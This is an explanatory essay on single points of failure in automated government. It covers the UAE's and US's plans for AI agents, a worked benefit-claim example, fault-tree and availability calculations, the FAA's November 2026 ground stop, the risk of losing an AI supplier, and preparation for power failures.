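# Single points of failure in automated governance

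## What automated governance is and how it can fail

Automated governance is public administration in which software keeps the authoritative record, applies the rule or makes the decision. Examples include a land register that exists only as a database and a tax office whose computers assess most returns before any official opens them. States have worked this way for decades, mostly without serious problems, but it can concentrate risk. If a whole country's pensions run through one program, a power cut, a bug or a dishonest developer can affect every pensioner on the same day.

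A single point of failure is a part, person or supplier whose failure alone stops or corrupts the whole system. It may be a server, a power line, the only administrator who has the password, or a company whose bankruptcy would leave nobody able to repair the code.

### Records, rules and discretion

In the mildest form of automated governance, software keeps the official record and people still make the decisions. In November 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) put a public body, the Emirates Genome Council, in charge of setting up a National Genomic Database. It will serve as the national reference for genetic data, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency. The database is still only planned, but doctors and researchers who rely on a national reference will tend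 to treat its contents as fact, so a wrong entry can do harm even when no decision is automated.

Software that applies written rules goes a step further. Khaleej Times' *UAE automates health insurance checks for work permits* (2026) describes how the UAE's labour ministry now links work permits to health insurance. Employers used to upload proof of cover. Now the ministry's system checks for a valid policy, and without one it will not issue or renew a permit, whether for company staff or for domestic helpers. The rule requires little judgment, since a policy that meets the basic requirements either exists or doesn't. But the check relies on insurance data, so a worker whose policy is missing from the data by mistake will fail it, just like a worker who has no policy.

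The furthest degree of automation is a learned model that exercises discretion. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, and discretion is the choice left where the written rules don't settle the answer. Luukas Ilves co-founded the Agentic State initiative, which promotes AI agents in government. In RBC-Ukraine's *Украина среди пяти стран, наиболее активно экспериментирующих с агентным государством*, he says that older government software automated cases with a clear right answer, such as entitlement to a payment or a change of address, while agents are useful where someone must use judgement, as with building permits. His example is a 15-minute building certificate from Ukraine's construction inspectorate, which he says would have been impossible without AI. Ilves is an advocate, and readers can't tell from the certificate's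 speed how much of the judgement the model exercises and how much an official checks.

In practice, the degrees of automation mix. The UAE labour ministry also runs an AI system that checks passports, employment contracts and photograph quality for work permits. According to the ministry's own figures, reported in Gulf News' *UAE labour market*, the system has processed more than 11 million transactions automatically and cut review time from about ten minutes to less than one. The ministry has also announced that "automation and AI" completed around 13 million transactions without human intervention in 2025, up to 10 December. That number combines fixed rules and learned models, so it is good evidence of scale but not of how much discretion the ministry has handed over.

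### Governments that are turning to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) stresses that agents plan and adapt to context as well as executing rules set in advance. An auditor may therefore have no rule to compare an agent's result with.

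The UAE has the boldest declared plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time," he said of AI (Computer Weekly, *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). Officials rolled out early public-service agents at a government retreat (The Media Line, *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their agents. Two days later the government named the platform's first 17 partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). In March 2027 a concierge agent called Mira should open to everyone who uses federal services. The Cabinet has told all federal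 entities to connect their services to it, WAM reports.

It is less clear how many decisions this will hand over. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones, but that trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The strategy also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. Checking that would require defining an error and counting how many the government makes now. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns that AI agents still make mistakes and can amplify bias, and that they will face little oversight in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom.

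US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Office of Management and Budget figures cited in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). The total does not measure how many decisions agencies have delegated to AI, because a use can be as simple as summarising documents. More than half of federal agencies are planning pilots with AI agents, while fewer than a third have an oversight framework in place, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*. Albania has an AI system that its prime minister calls a minister. Ilves says that his initiative is tracking hundreds of cases in which governments have introduced agents, but he does not think any country has yet made the systemic change he has in mind.

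### One benefit claim, three failures

An automated system can stop working, run but produce wrong results (error), or run as someone has secretly manipulated it to run (subversion). A hypothetical benefit claim shows how different these failures look from the outside.

Suppose a benefit goes to anyone with a monthly income below 1,000 euros. Marta's employer pays her 900 euros every four weeks. That makes thirteen payments a year, or 975 euros a month on average, so she qualifies on a natural reading of the rule.

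On the day Marta applies, the system is down. She sees an error page, and the clerk at the counter cannot open her file either. No other claimant in the country can use the system, as happened to users of many South Korean public services after a fire at a government data centre in 2025. The outage can be very harmful, since Marta may miss her rent, but nobody has to investigate whether something is wrong, because the operators and the newspapers know within minutes.

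Now suppose the system is running but has a bug in how it interprets wages. It adds up the wages that arrive in each calendar month. Marta has thirteen paydays a year, so at least one month contains two. In that month the program counts 1,800 euros and she gets a refusal. Her letter looks like any correct refusal letter, and the operators' screens show a healthy system with normal response times. Marta may suspect a mistake, or she may assume the computer is right and borrow money. Thousands of people on the same pay cycle get the same letter, in different months and different towns, and each sees only their own case. An error in the claimants' favour would be even harder to spot, because the people who know about it have no reason to complain.

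In the last version, a developer has added a hidden condition that sends claims from certain postcodes to a queue no official ever opens. Marta lives in one of those postcodes, and to her the office just seems slow. Deliberate tampering like this is hard to notice for all the same reasons as an ordinary bug, and the developer can also plan around the testers. They can leave the condition switched off for test claims, keep the number of affected people small enough to pass for chance, or alter the logs.

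Anyone can detect a stoppage from a single observation, but detecting an error or a subversion requires an independent idea of the right answer and usually many cases to compare. This also limits how much an emergency off-switch can help. PYMNTS reports that fewer than a third of US federal agencies have a documented "kill switch" procedure for agents. That is a real gap, but a kill switch only turns an error or a subversion into a stoppage. Somebody must first notice that the results are wrong, and the office then needs a way to pay Marta without the system.

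### What "correct" means for a program

Whether Marta's refusal was a software bug depends on the specification, the description of what the program is supposed to do. "Pay if income is below the limit" leaves open what counts as income and over what period. Suppose the specification fills this gap by requiring the program to add up all wages that arrive in the calendar month and pay if the total is less than 1,000 euros.

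Verification is checking that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification is to pay people with incomes of less than 1,000 euros, a tester would try incomes of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 euros and expect the program to pay only at 999. If a programmer had typed "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", the program would also pay at 1,000 euros, and the test would catch the error.

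Verification takes the specification as correct, so it would not catch what happened to Marta. The program followed its specification when it added up her wages for the calendar month and refused her. The fault is in the specification, and finding it takes validation, which means checking that the specification matches what the law or the public requires. If parliament meant to help people who live on less than 1,000 euros a month, the calendar-month reading is wrong for her. Somebody who wants to manipulate a system may also do better to change the specification than the code, because a program that correctly applies a skewed definition of income will pass every test against that specification.

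With learned models, the problem starts with the specification. "Issue a certificate if the documents describe a safe building" states an aim but gives no step-by-step test of safety that a checker could apply to the program. Testers can compare the model's decisions with those of experienced inspectors on a sample of past applications. This is useful, but inspectors disagree with each other, and good results on a sample are only statistical evidence about the next case. The results can also become outdated. Engin and colleagues point out that a change in how an agency collects data can silently degrade a model's performance, so a model that did well at launch may do badly two years later even though nobody has changed it.

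### When separate parts fail together

The obvious protection against a stoppage is a second copy of the system. If the benefit system runs on two servers in two cities, a fire in one city no longer stops it. But both servers will still refuse Marta, because they run the same program. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. That reason may be a bug, a shared supplier, a shared electricity substation, a shared administrator's password or a misreading of the law in the specification.

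The UAE's FedAI platform shows why the two ideas need separate checks. Its National AI Gateway gives federal bodies what WAM calls "a single secure point of access". This need not be a single point of failure if several independent machines and suppliers support it and any of them can take over. But the platform also lets government bodies share solutions to save money and time, and a flaw in a shared solution would reach every ministry that adopted it, however many machines were running. The US government's America.gov website, which opened in September 2026 as a single point of entry for federal information, is a milder case. Amy Gleason, the administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, explains in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* that people may also go to an agency's own website or use an AI assistant. These alternatives protect the public if one website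 fails, but not if they all rely on the same agency database and that database breaks.

Engin and colleagues describe the state's digital systems as a stack of infrastructure, data, algorithms and public-facing services, in which a failure at any point can spread to the rest. They recommend separate components with clear interfaces, and someone responsible for what crosses each boundary, rather than one central controller.

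### One program or many offices

One argument against relying on a single system is that its errors can affect every decision at once. Suppose 100 local offices each handle 1,000 claims a year, and each has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule and deciding all its claims wrongly. If the offices err independently, about five will misread the rule, making 5,000 bad decisions, and the chance that all 100 will is practically nil. If one program with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule replaces them, the expected number of bad decisions is still 5,000, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 100,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, rises from about 2,200 decisions to about 21,800.

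Whether that is worse depends on how many errors a country can handle at once. Appeal tribunals that cope with 5,000 wrong refusals may collapse under 100,000. A single program also removes a source of information, and this loss seems to me too easy to overlook. Disagreement between offices is a warning that something may be wrong. A claimant who hears that people like her get the benefit in the next town has a reason to appeal, and a journalist has a story. When one program treats everyone alike, nobody can make that comparison. Someone who wants to corrupt decisions nationwide also needs to reach only one developer instead of a hundred office managers.

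This argument overstates how independent local offices are. They follow the same circulars and send their staff to the same training courses, so they can all misread a rule in the same way. They can also have single points of failure. In a small office, one official may be the only person who understands the files, and the work stops when that official falls ill or retires. Officials can take bribes, and a cash bribe leaves less of a trace than a change to a well-kept codebase. An auditor also has almost nothing to work with when a clerk refuses a claim with two words in the margin.

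Software can do better on each of these counts, if its owners want it to. It can log the inputs and the rule behind every decision. If an error is found, the agency can correct the program once and rerun the old claims, instead of having a hundred offices reopen their files by hand. Auditors can test a copy of the program on a million invented claims, or on the same claim under two different surnames, which they cannot do with a clerk.

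Caputo builds a legal argument on this, starting from the observation that human administration is already very hard to inspect. In the United States, a recent revision of one number in the standard for fine-particle air pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. He argues that AI could make such decisions easier to understand, provided that agencies document the purpose, testing and versions of each system and that courts defer to agencies only where they have audited the system properly. One audit can cover many decisions, so oversight need not grow as fast as the caseload. Caputo makes this conditional on testing in each field, monitoring and legal safeguards.

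The two sides disagree mainly about those conditions. Software can be open to inspection without anyone inspecting it or being able to. Engin and colleagues cite the Basel II banking rules, under which large banks disclosed their internal risk models to regulators who lacked the technical capacity to assess them. The consequences became visible only in the crisis of 2008. They also argue that accountability requires a person or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule, so logs and audits are not enough. Many agencies are also short of staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

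## Finding single points of failure and calculating downtime

To protect a service against stoppages, engineers first list what can stop it. They usually do this by mapping everything the service depends on, then turning the map into a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the smaller failures that could cause it.

### From a dependency map to a fault tree

The map should start from something the public would recognise, such as "a clerk can decide Marta's claim today". "The server is running" is a poor starting point because a server can run while nobody can log in. Below the starting point, the analyst lists each thing the service needs, then what each of those things needs, until reaching things outside the agency's control, such as the national grid. The analyst also notes whether each item needs everything below it or only one of the alternatives.

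A small map for an imaginary benefit office might look like this:

| Item | What it needs | All or any? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a claim | Login service (L), records database (R), application, network connection | All |
| Application | Server 1 (S1), server 2 (S2) | Any |
| Network connection | Line 1, line 2 | Any |
| Line 1 | Its own cable and equipment (N1), the duct under the street (D) | All |
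| Line 2 | Its own cable and equipment (N2), the same duct (D) | All |

The fault tree begins with the opposite statement, "no clerk can decide a claim", which engineers call the top event. Every "all" in the map becomes an OR in the tree, because losing any one of the items is enough to cause the failure. Every "any" becomes an AND, because all the alternatives have to fail. With + for OR and × for AND, the tree for the benefit office is:

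no decisions = L + R + (S1 × S2) + (N1 + D) × (N2 + D)

A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every failure in it is needed to cause that event. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst multiplies out the brackets as in school algebra, with two extra rules. A failure combined with itself is the same failure, so D × D = D. A combination that contains a smaller cut set is redundant, so if a collapsed duct cuts off the office by itself, the analyst drops "duct and line 1". The last two brackets therefore simplify to (N1 × N2) + D.

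That leaves five minimal cut sets: {L}, {R}, {D}, {S1, S2} and {N1, N2}. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so this office has three. The login service and the database are obvious from the map. The duct is easier to overlook because the office pays for two lines, perhaps from two different companies, and its network diagram will show both.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, lost both the primary and backup circuits of a regional radar facility on 21 September 2026 when a single fibre-optic cable in New Jersey was severed, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). Flights across the Northeast were delayed for hours.

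A service with a two-member cut set can also be less reliable than it looks. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled the primary and secondary data paths for Dallas's two main airports. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas* reports that the FAA also blamed its network contractor, L3Harris, for failing to ensure that the redundancy worked. If a backup is already broken, the failure of the primary alone will stop the service, and nobody may know the backup is broken until then. An analyst should therefore count a backup only if someone has recently switched to it and seen it carry the load.

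### Dependencies that maps miss

People tend to draw maps from memory or from purchase records. They leave out things that nobody buys separately and things that have never failed before. These are worth checking on any map:

- Login services. Both copies of a program may send users to the same central service to check their passwords. If the engineers' repair tools use it too, its failure can lock them out of the machines they need to fix.
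- Name servers, which translate the name of a website or machine into the numerical address that computers use. When they stop answering, every other server can be healthy and still be impossible to find.
- Network links. Two contracts can mean one trench, one bridge or one exchange building, so the agency needs the physical routes from its carriers.
- Certificates. A certificate is a file that proves to a browser that it has reached the right server, and it has an expiry date. Two servers with the same certificate become unreachable in the same second. This is an embarrassing way to fail, because anyone could have read the date months earlier.
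- The only person with a password, a hardware key or an understanding of the old payment code. One test is to have colleagues restore the service while that person is on leave with their phone off.
- A contractor that supplies several parts of the system, or that alone knows how to repair it.

The list of single points of failure should also include maintenance work. In January 2023 the FAA suspended domestic departures for a few hours after its system of hazard notices for pilots failed. Contractor staff had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the live database with its backup, according to The Hill's *FAA identifies contractor involved in outage that cause nationwide ground stop*. A person or script that can write to both databases can break both, even though a map of the system would show two databases that could each do the job.

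Interviews will find some of these dependencies. Network traffic is better evidence, because a month of recorded connections will include machines that nobody remembered to mention. The strongest test is to switch a part off at a quiet hour and see what stops. Many agencies will be reluctant to do this with a live system, which suggests that the staff do not trust their own map of its dependencies.

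### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the FAA ordered departing aircraft across the United States to stay on the ground. This ground stop was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Air traffic control is only partly automated, since human controllers direct the aircraft, but their radar pictures and radio calls travel over one national network. L3Harris has operated the network since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

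L3Harris was replacing old copper lines in this network with fibre-optic ones. At each site, technicians had to install a device from Juniper, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns, to translate between the old equipment and the new. They had installed the same type of device at least 68 times without trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026).

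The trouble began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports the account that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians first tried to install the device on 21 October and failed. On 13 November a technician tried again, unaware that a fault in the primary fibre line was preventing the device from configuring properly, and forced the installation through. This caused what Bedford called a "cascading event" on the backup copper line, and a flood of messages spread across the network.

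The flood consisted of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* points out that a modern network can typically handle hundreds of thousands. But some of the FAA's equipment was very old. Burke's *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026) quotes Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, as saying that the flood hit Cisco machines from 2001, while the new equipment he had installed stayed up. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, was also sending out excess traffic. L3Harris had replaced the router there three weeks earlier, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

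Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines. The instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, the FAA ordered departures to stop at 3:54 and it lifted the order at 8:15, according to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites. The FAA then disabled the broadcast function, which sends a message to many receivers at once, on the devices at fault and about 60 similar ones, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

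Some radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed up, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to them. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all of them landed safely. Life-saving, police and military flights continued. Onboard collision-avoidance equipment also kept working, because it relies mainly on signals between aircraft and needs little from the ground network. An analyst can find what would keep working in a similar failure by crossing out the largest shared component on any dependency map and seeing what is left.

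The disruption lasted much longer than the fault. Business Standard reports that at least 827 flights diverted, most of them back to the airport they had left, and that more than 11,500 were cancelled or late on the Sunday, two days after the network had recovered. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. After an outage, a benefit office would similarly face a backlog of claims and of payments that people had been counting on.

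### Why the backups did not help

A fault tree that treated the lines as independent would make this event look practically impossible. Each centre loses its feeds only if both its primary line P and its backup line B fail. Suppose each line is down 1% of the time, which is probably pessimistic. A given centre then loses both lines 0.01% of the time, and the chance that 17 particular centres do so at once is 1 in 10⁶⁸.

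The missing event is the flood, F, which could disrupt either line at any centre. With F included, the expression for one centre's failure is (P + F) × (B + F), which reduces to (P × B) + F. The same F appears in the expression for every centre, so F alone is enough to make them all fail, and it is a one-member cut set despite the backups.

On Bedford's account, four conditions combined to cause the flood: a faulty fibre line, a technician who forced the installation, an active broadcast function, and old routers that could not cope with the traffic. The old routers were there every day and the broadcast function was evidently on in dozens of devices, so only a cable fault and one person's decision on a Friday afternoon were still needed. Bedford called the weakness "a dormant vulnerability" and said that the FAA was looking for similar flaws elsewhere. Amarillo fits this explanation less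 neatly, since its router had been in place for weeks. Duffy said that the El Dorado work appeared to have triggered the trouble in Amarillo, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

The 68 earlier installations were weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each installation had a 1% chance of causing a flood, independently of the others, the chance of no floods in 68 installations would be 0.99 to the power of 68, or about 50%. Even if the risk were 4% per installation, there would be about a one in sixteen chance of no floods. L3Harris also says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites, which would be much stronger evidence if those sites had the same device and settings, and the same old routers nearby.

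The FAA's work schedule suggests that it, too, underestimated how much disruption a remote site could cause. Technicians generally maintained major air traffic facilities at night but worked at remote sites by day, when a mistake would affect far more flights. The FAA has said it will reconsider this practice.

### The dispute over the cause

The companies and officials disagree about which condition to blame. L3Harris blames an "incompatibility" between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre, and says it has asked the manufacturer to modify its software. HPE said the next day that nobody had asked it for a software update. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, says the device was not a router and "operated as configured". He told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that someone had enabled multicasting,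 another way of sending one message to many receivers, although this use did not require it.

Bedford blamed both a bad installation and a flaw in the network's design. The next day, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee, "This was our vendor's error." He said the vendor, L3Harris, had configured and placed the router so that messages circulated repeatedly. He considered the router itself sound, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

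These accounts are more compatible than the quarrel suggests. If the flood needed all four conditions, removing any one would have prevented it, and each party can truthfully point to a condition that was someone else's responsibility. Each party also has an interest in which condition gets blamed. L3Harris has a contract to protect, HPE has a product to sell, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion to replace the old equipment.

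By early December 2026, the investigation had not settled whether the two types of router are incompatible even with the correct settings. If they are, even a careful technician could cause another flood somewhere else. If the settings were the whole problem, a configuration check before each installation might be enough. The FAA did not need an answer before it disabled the broadcast function, and removing the condition that is easiest to remove everywhere is usually a sensible first repair.

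The dispute also shows how a contractor can become a single point of failure. L3Harris owns the network, so Duffy says he cannot simply cancel it and move to another supplier. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that he also complained he could not get the network's logs "because they own it". L3Harris disputes this and says FAA officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Whoever is right, an agency should not have to argue about access after a failure. It can require in the contract that logs are copied continuously to a machine it controls. It can also require that a second firm has the documentation and access it would need to take over.

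An agency also needs staff who can read the logs. Duffy conceded that the FAA's oversight had fallen short and said that people with the right skills were hard to find, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). His department has asked its inspector general to examine L3Harris's testing before installation, the installation and the network monitoring.

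### Calculating availability

Cut sets show what can stop a system but not how much downtime to expect. For that, engineers use availability, the share of time in which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Here, MTBF (mean time between failures) means the average running time from one repair to the next failure. MTTR (mean time to repair) is the average time from a failure until the service is back, including the time to notice the failure and reach someone who can fix it. A server that runs for 1,000 hours on average and then takes 5 hours to restore has an availability of 1,000 / 1,005, or 99.5%, so it is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Cutting the repair time to 2.5 hours would raise availability by the same amount as doubling the running time to 2,000 hours, and it is often cheaper because it may only take a spare part and someone on call at night.

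When a service needs all of its parts, the parts are in series, and their availabilities multiply:

A = A1 × A2 × ... × An

Suppose the benefit system needs electricity, a network connection, a login service, a database and an application, each with an availability of 99.9%. Each part is down for less than nine hours a year. Together they have an availability of 0.999 to the power of 5, or 99.5%, which means about 44 hours of downtime a year. A supplier can therefore meet a target of 99.9% while the public gets a noticeably less reliable service.

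When either of two copies can do the job, the copies are in parallel. The service stops only if both are down, so the unavailabilities multiply:

A = 1 − (1 − A1) × (1 − A2)

If two independent copies are each available 99.5% of the time, both are down at once 0.0025% of the time (0.005 × 0.005), or about 13 minutes a year.

The analyst can do the same calculation for a whole fault tree by multiplying the unavailabilities within each minimal cut set and adding up the results, as long as the unavailabilities are small. In the imaginary benefit office, suppose the login service and the database are each down 0.1% of the time, the duct 0.01%, and each server and each line 0.5%. The total is 0.215%, or nearly 19 hours a year. The two redundant pairs contribute less than half an hour of this, even though their parts are the least reliable. Buying a third server would therefore waste money while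 the login service has no backup.

These formulas give long-run averages, which can hide the failures that matter most. Forty-four hours a year could mean seven minutes every night at 3 a.m., which few claimants would notice, or two days in the week when rent is due. The national ground stop lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes from order to release, or 0.05% of a year, so the system could have reported 99.95% availability for 2026 if nothing else had gone wrong nationally.

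The length of an outage depends on who measures it. Reports of the ground stop range from about four hours to nearly five, partly because they use different starting times, and cancellations continued for days. A contract should specify when an outage starts and whether it ends when the operator's server responds again or when the claimant's money arrives. It should also limit the length of any single outage, since an annual percentage alone allows one very long outage.

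### Allowing for shared causes

The 13-minute figure holds only if the two copies fail independently, and common-cause failures break that assumption. The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction of each copy's unavailability, written β (beta), comes from causes that bring down every copy together. The rest is independent. If each copy is unavailable for a fraction U of the time, then for two copies:

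unavailability ≈ βU + ((1 − β) × U)²

With U = 0.5% and β = 5%, the shared part of the downtime is 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.025% of the year, which is 2.2 hours. The independent part is 0.00475 squared, which adds about 12 minutes. Total downtime is about 2.4 hours a year, eleven times the figure for fully independent copies, even though 95% of each copy's downtime is still independent.

| Arrangement | Expected downtime a year |
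|---|---|
| One copy at 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two copies, fully independent | 13 minutes |
| Two copies, β = 1% | 39 minutes |
| Two copies, β = 5% | 2.4 hours |
| Two copies, β = 10% | 4.6 hours |
| Three copies, β = 5% | 2.2 hours |

At a β of 5%, a third copy saves only about 12 minutes of downtime a year, because it doesn't address the causes of failure that the copies share. Reducing β from 5% to 1% saves an hour and three-quarters. So once there are two working copies, the money is usually better spent on making them less alike, for instance by giving them separate power and login services and doing maintenance on different days.

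The weak point of the model is β, which is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. An agency may run two copies for years without seeing one, and its records will then be consistent with a β of either zero or 5%. Values from other industries may not transfer, and a supplier who wants to sell a second copy has a reason to choose a low value. Calculating the downtime for several values, as in the table, is more honest than relying on one, and it shows whether the decision changes.

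The model also treats every shared cause as equally harmful, although some stop two servers and others stop a country. Bedford told Congress that the FAA's telecommunications system "breaks every day" somewhere, and that redundancy often keeps the faults from disrupting flights. This is good evidence that the backups work against ordinary, local faults, but not that they would work against a flood that reaches everyone's primary and backup lines. A long record of harmless faults makes it easier to wrongly assume that they would.

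### Losing an AI supplier

An agency that uses a learned model usually rents it from the company that trained it. The model runs on the supplier's computers or in a commercial cloud, and the agency's software sends it questions over the internet. The supplier therefore belongs on the dependency map. The agency can lose access to the model in at least three ways: the supplier's service can crash, the supplier can withdraw the model for safety or commercial reasons, or a government or court can bar the agency from using it.

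A cloud company's crash, a model's withdrawal and a ban on its developer need different backups. If the same model is available through two cloud companies, a crash at one need not stop the agency's work, but the agency loses both copies if the developer withdraws the model. A second model from the same developer may still be available after a withdrawal, but not after a ban on the developer. Only a model from another supplier, or a way of working without a model, covers all three.

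A withdrawal or a ban also takes much longer to recover from than a crash. Suppose a supplier delivers the 99.9% availability it promised, so that crashes cause less than nine hours of downtime a year. Suppose too that the agency loses the model altogether after five years of use on average, and needs 30 days to choose, test and connect a replacement. The agency is then without a model for 30 / (1,825 + 30), or 1.6%, of the time, which averages 142 hours a year. The supplier's availability figure leaves out this much larger source of downtime. If the agency had already tested a second model and could switch in a day, the 142 hours would fall to about five. These figures are invented, but the agency can substitute its own estimates.

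Testing takes most of those 30 days. A replacement server runs the same program as the old one, but a replacement model may refuse applicants whom the old model would have approved. An agency that rushes the switch may restore service but make wrong decisions. It can prepare by keeping a set of past cases with known correct answers and regularly testing the second model on them.

In 2026, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, OpenAI's pause in September and the US government's dispute with Anthropic put this kind of dependency in the news. A government user can't tell from such news alone whether its service will stop. A developer that pauses only the training of new models can keep running those already in use, but if it stops running a finished model, every service that relies on that model may stop the same day. A ban might cover one ministry or the whole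 government, and might extend to contractors. An agency needs to know which model version it uses, through which company, under whose contract, and how much notice it would get.

Dependencies that come through contractors are the hardest to map. A ministry may have no contract with any AI company and still depend on one, because the firm that maintains its case-management software has built a rented model into the product. The invoice will list only the software. The ministry has to ask each software supplier which outside models its product calls and what the product does when a model fails to respond, then block the connection in a test system to check the supplier's answer.

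## Preparing for power failure, fire and ransomware

Every server on a dependency map needs electricity, an intact building and readable data. A blackout, a fire or an attack on the data can disable two servers in the same room at once.

### From the grid to the cooling system

A data centre normally runs on electricity from the public grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over, but they need time to start. Until they do, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keep current flowing to the servers without a break.

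The times below are rules of thumb, and an operator should replace them with measurements from its own site.

| Stage | Typical time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Runs until the next blackout | Line faults, voltage swings |
| Transfer switch, which moves the load from grid to generator | Seconds | It sticks, or switches to a generator that isn't ready |
| UPS batteries | Last 5 to 15 minutes | Old cells hold less charge than expected, or a cell catches fire |
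| Generator | Starts in 10 seconds to a minute | Flat starter battery, dirty fuel, overheating |
| Fuel | Lasts one to three days | The tank is half empty, or deliveries stop |
| Cooling | Servers can overheat within minutes without it | Pumps or fans have no backup power, or restart too slowly |

The batteries also give staff time to deal with a generator that won't start. If the batteries last ten minutes and the nearest technician is 40 minutes away, staff can only use that time to shut the servers down cleanly. Cooling is easy to forget. Many sites leave their chillers off the UPS to save battery capacity, so the servers keep producing heat while the generators start and the chillers restart.

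A site that burns 150 litres of fuel an hour can run for 40 hours on a full 6,000-litre tank, but for less than 27 if months of generator tests have drawn the tank down to 4,000 litres. Starting the generator without connecting it to anything also does little to test the transfer switch or the cooling. The better test is to disconnect the grid while the servers are working and wait long enough for the room to warm up.

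On-site power problems are still the leading cause of serious data centre outages. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report for the Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found that these problems are mainly failures of UPS systems, transfer switches and generators. They don't expect grid failures to be a primary cause, because a resilient data centre should have its own power. But they warn that a blackout can still stop a site if the switch to backup power fails or diesel isn't delivered.

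In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, half of 754 operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one in ten of these outages was serious or severe. Donnellan and colleagues report that human error contributed to nine out of ten outages. The most common error is failing to follow established procedures, according to a press release from the institute. The answers are anonymous and vary with the respondent's job, so the ranking of causes is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

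According to the same report, outages increasingly come from interactions between systems and less often from a single point of failure. The US ground stop, which needed four conditions at once, fits that description.

### When the network and the offices lose power too

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the final report by its 49-member expert panel. The panel found no single cause. Oscillations, gaps in voltage control and sudden drops in generators' output combined to push the voltage up, and generators disconnected one after another. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

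Restoring power took much longer. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so operators had to begin with the few that can start without it, a procedure called a black start. Some of the first attempts failed. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight small working "islands" of grid to join together by 15:30, and that Portugal's transmission system was complete again at 00:22. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), energised its last substations by 04:00 and had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the blackout began.

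A data centre with 40 hours of diesel could have kept running throughout the blackout, but few people could have used it. The Spanish newspaper El País, quoted by Carbon Brief, reported that the blackout paralysed telecommunications, roads, railway stations, airports, shops and buildings, but not hospitals. If Marta had wanted to claim her benefit that afternoon, the records database might have been working while the clerk's computer, the office router and the nearest phone mast were all out of service.

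An agency therefore needs to decide which tasks must continue in a regional blackout, and provide power and a connection for every step of those tasks. It could equip a few offices in each region with a generator and a satellite link. The other offices will need a way to work on paper. The agency could also send payment instructions to the banks several days early, so that a blackout on payday delays fewer payments.

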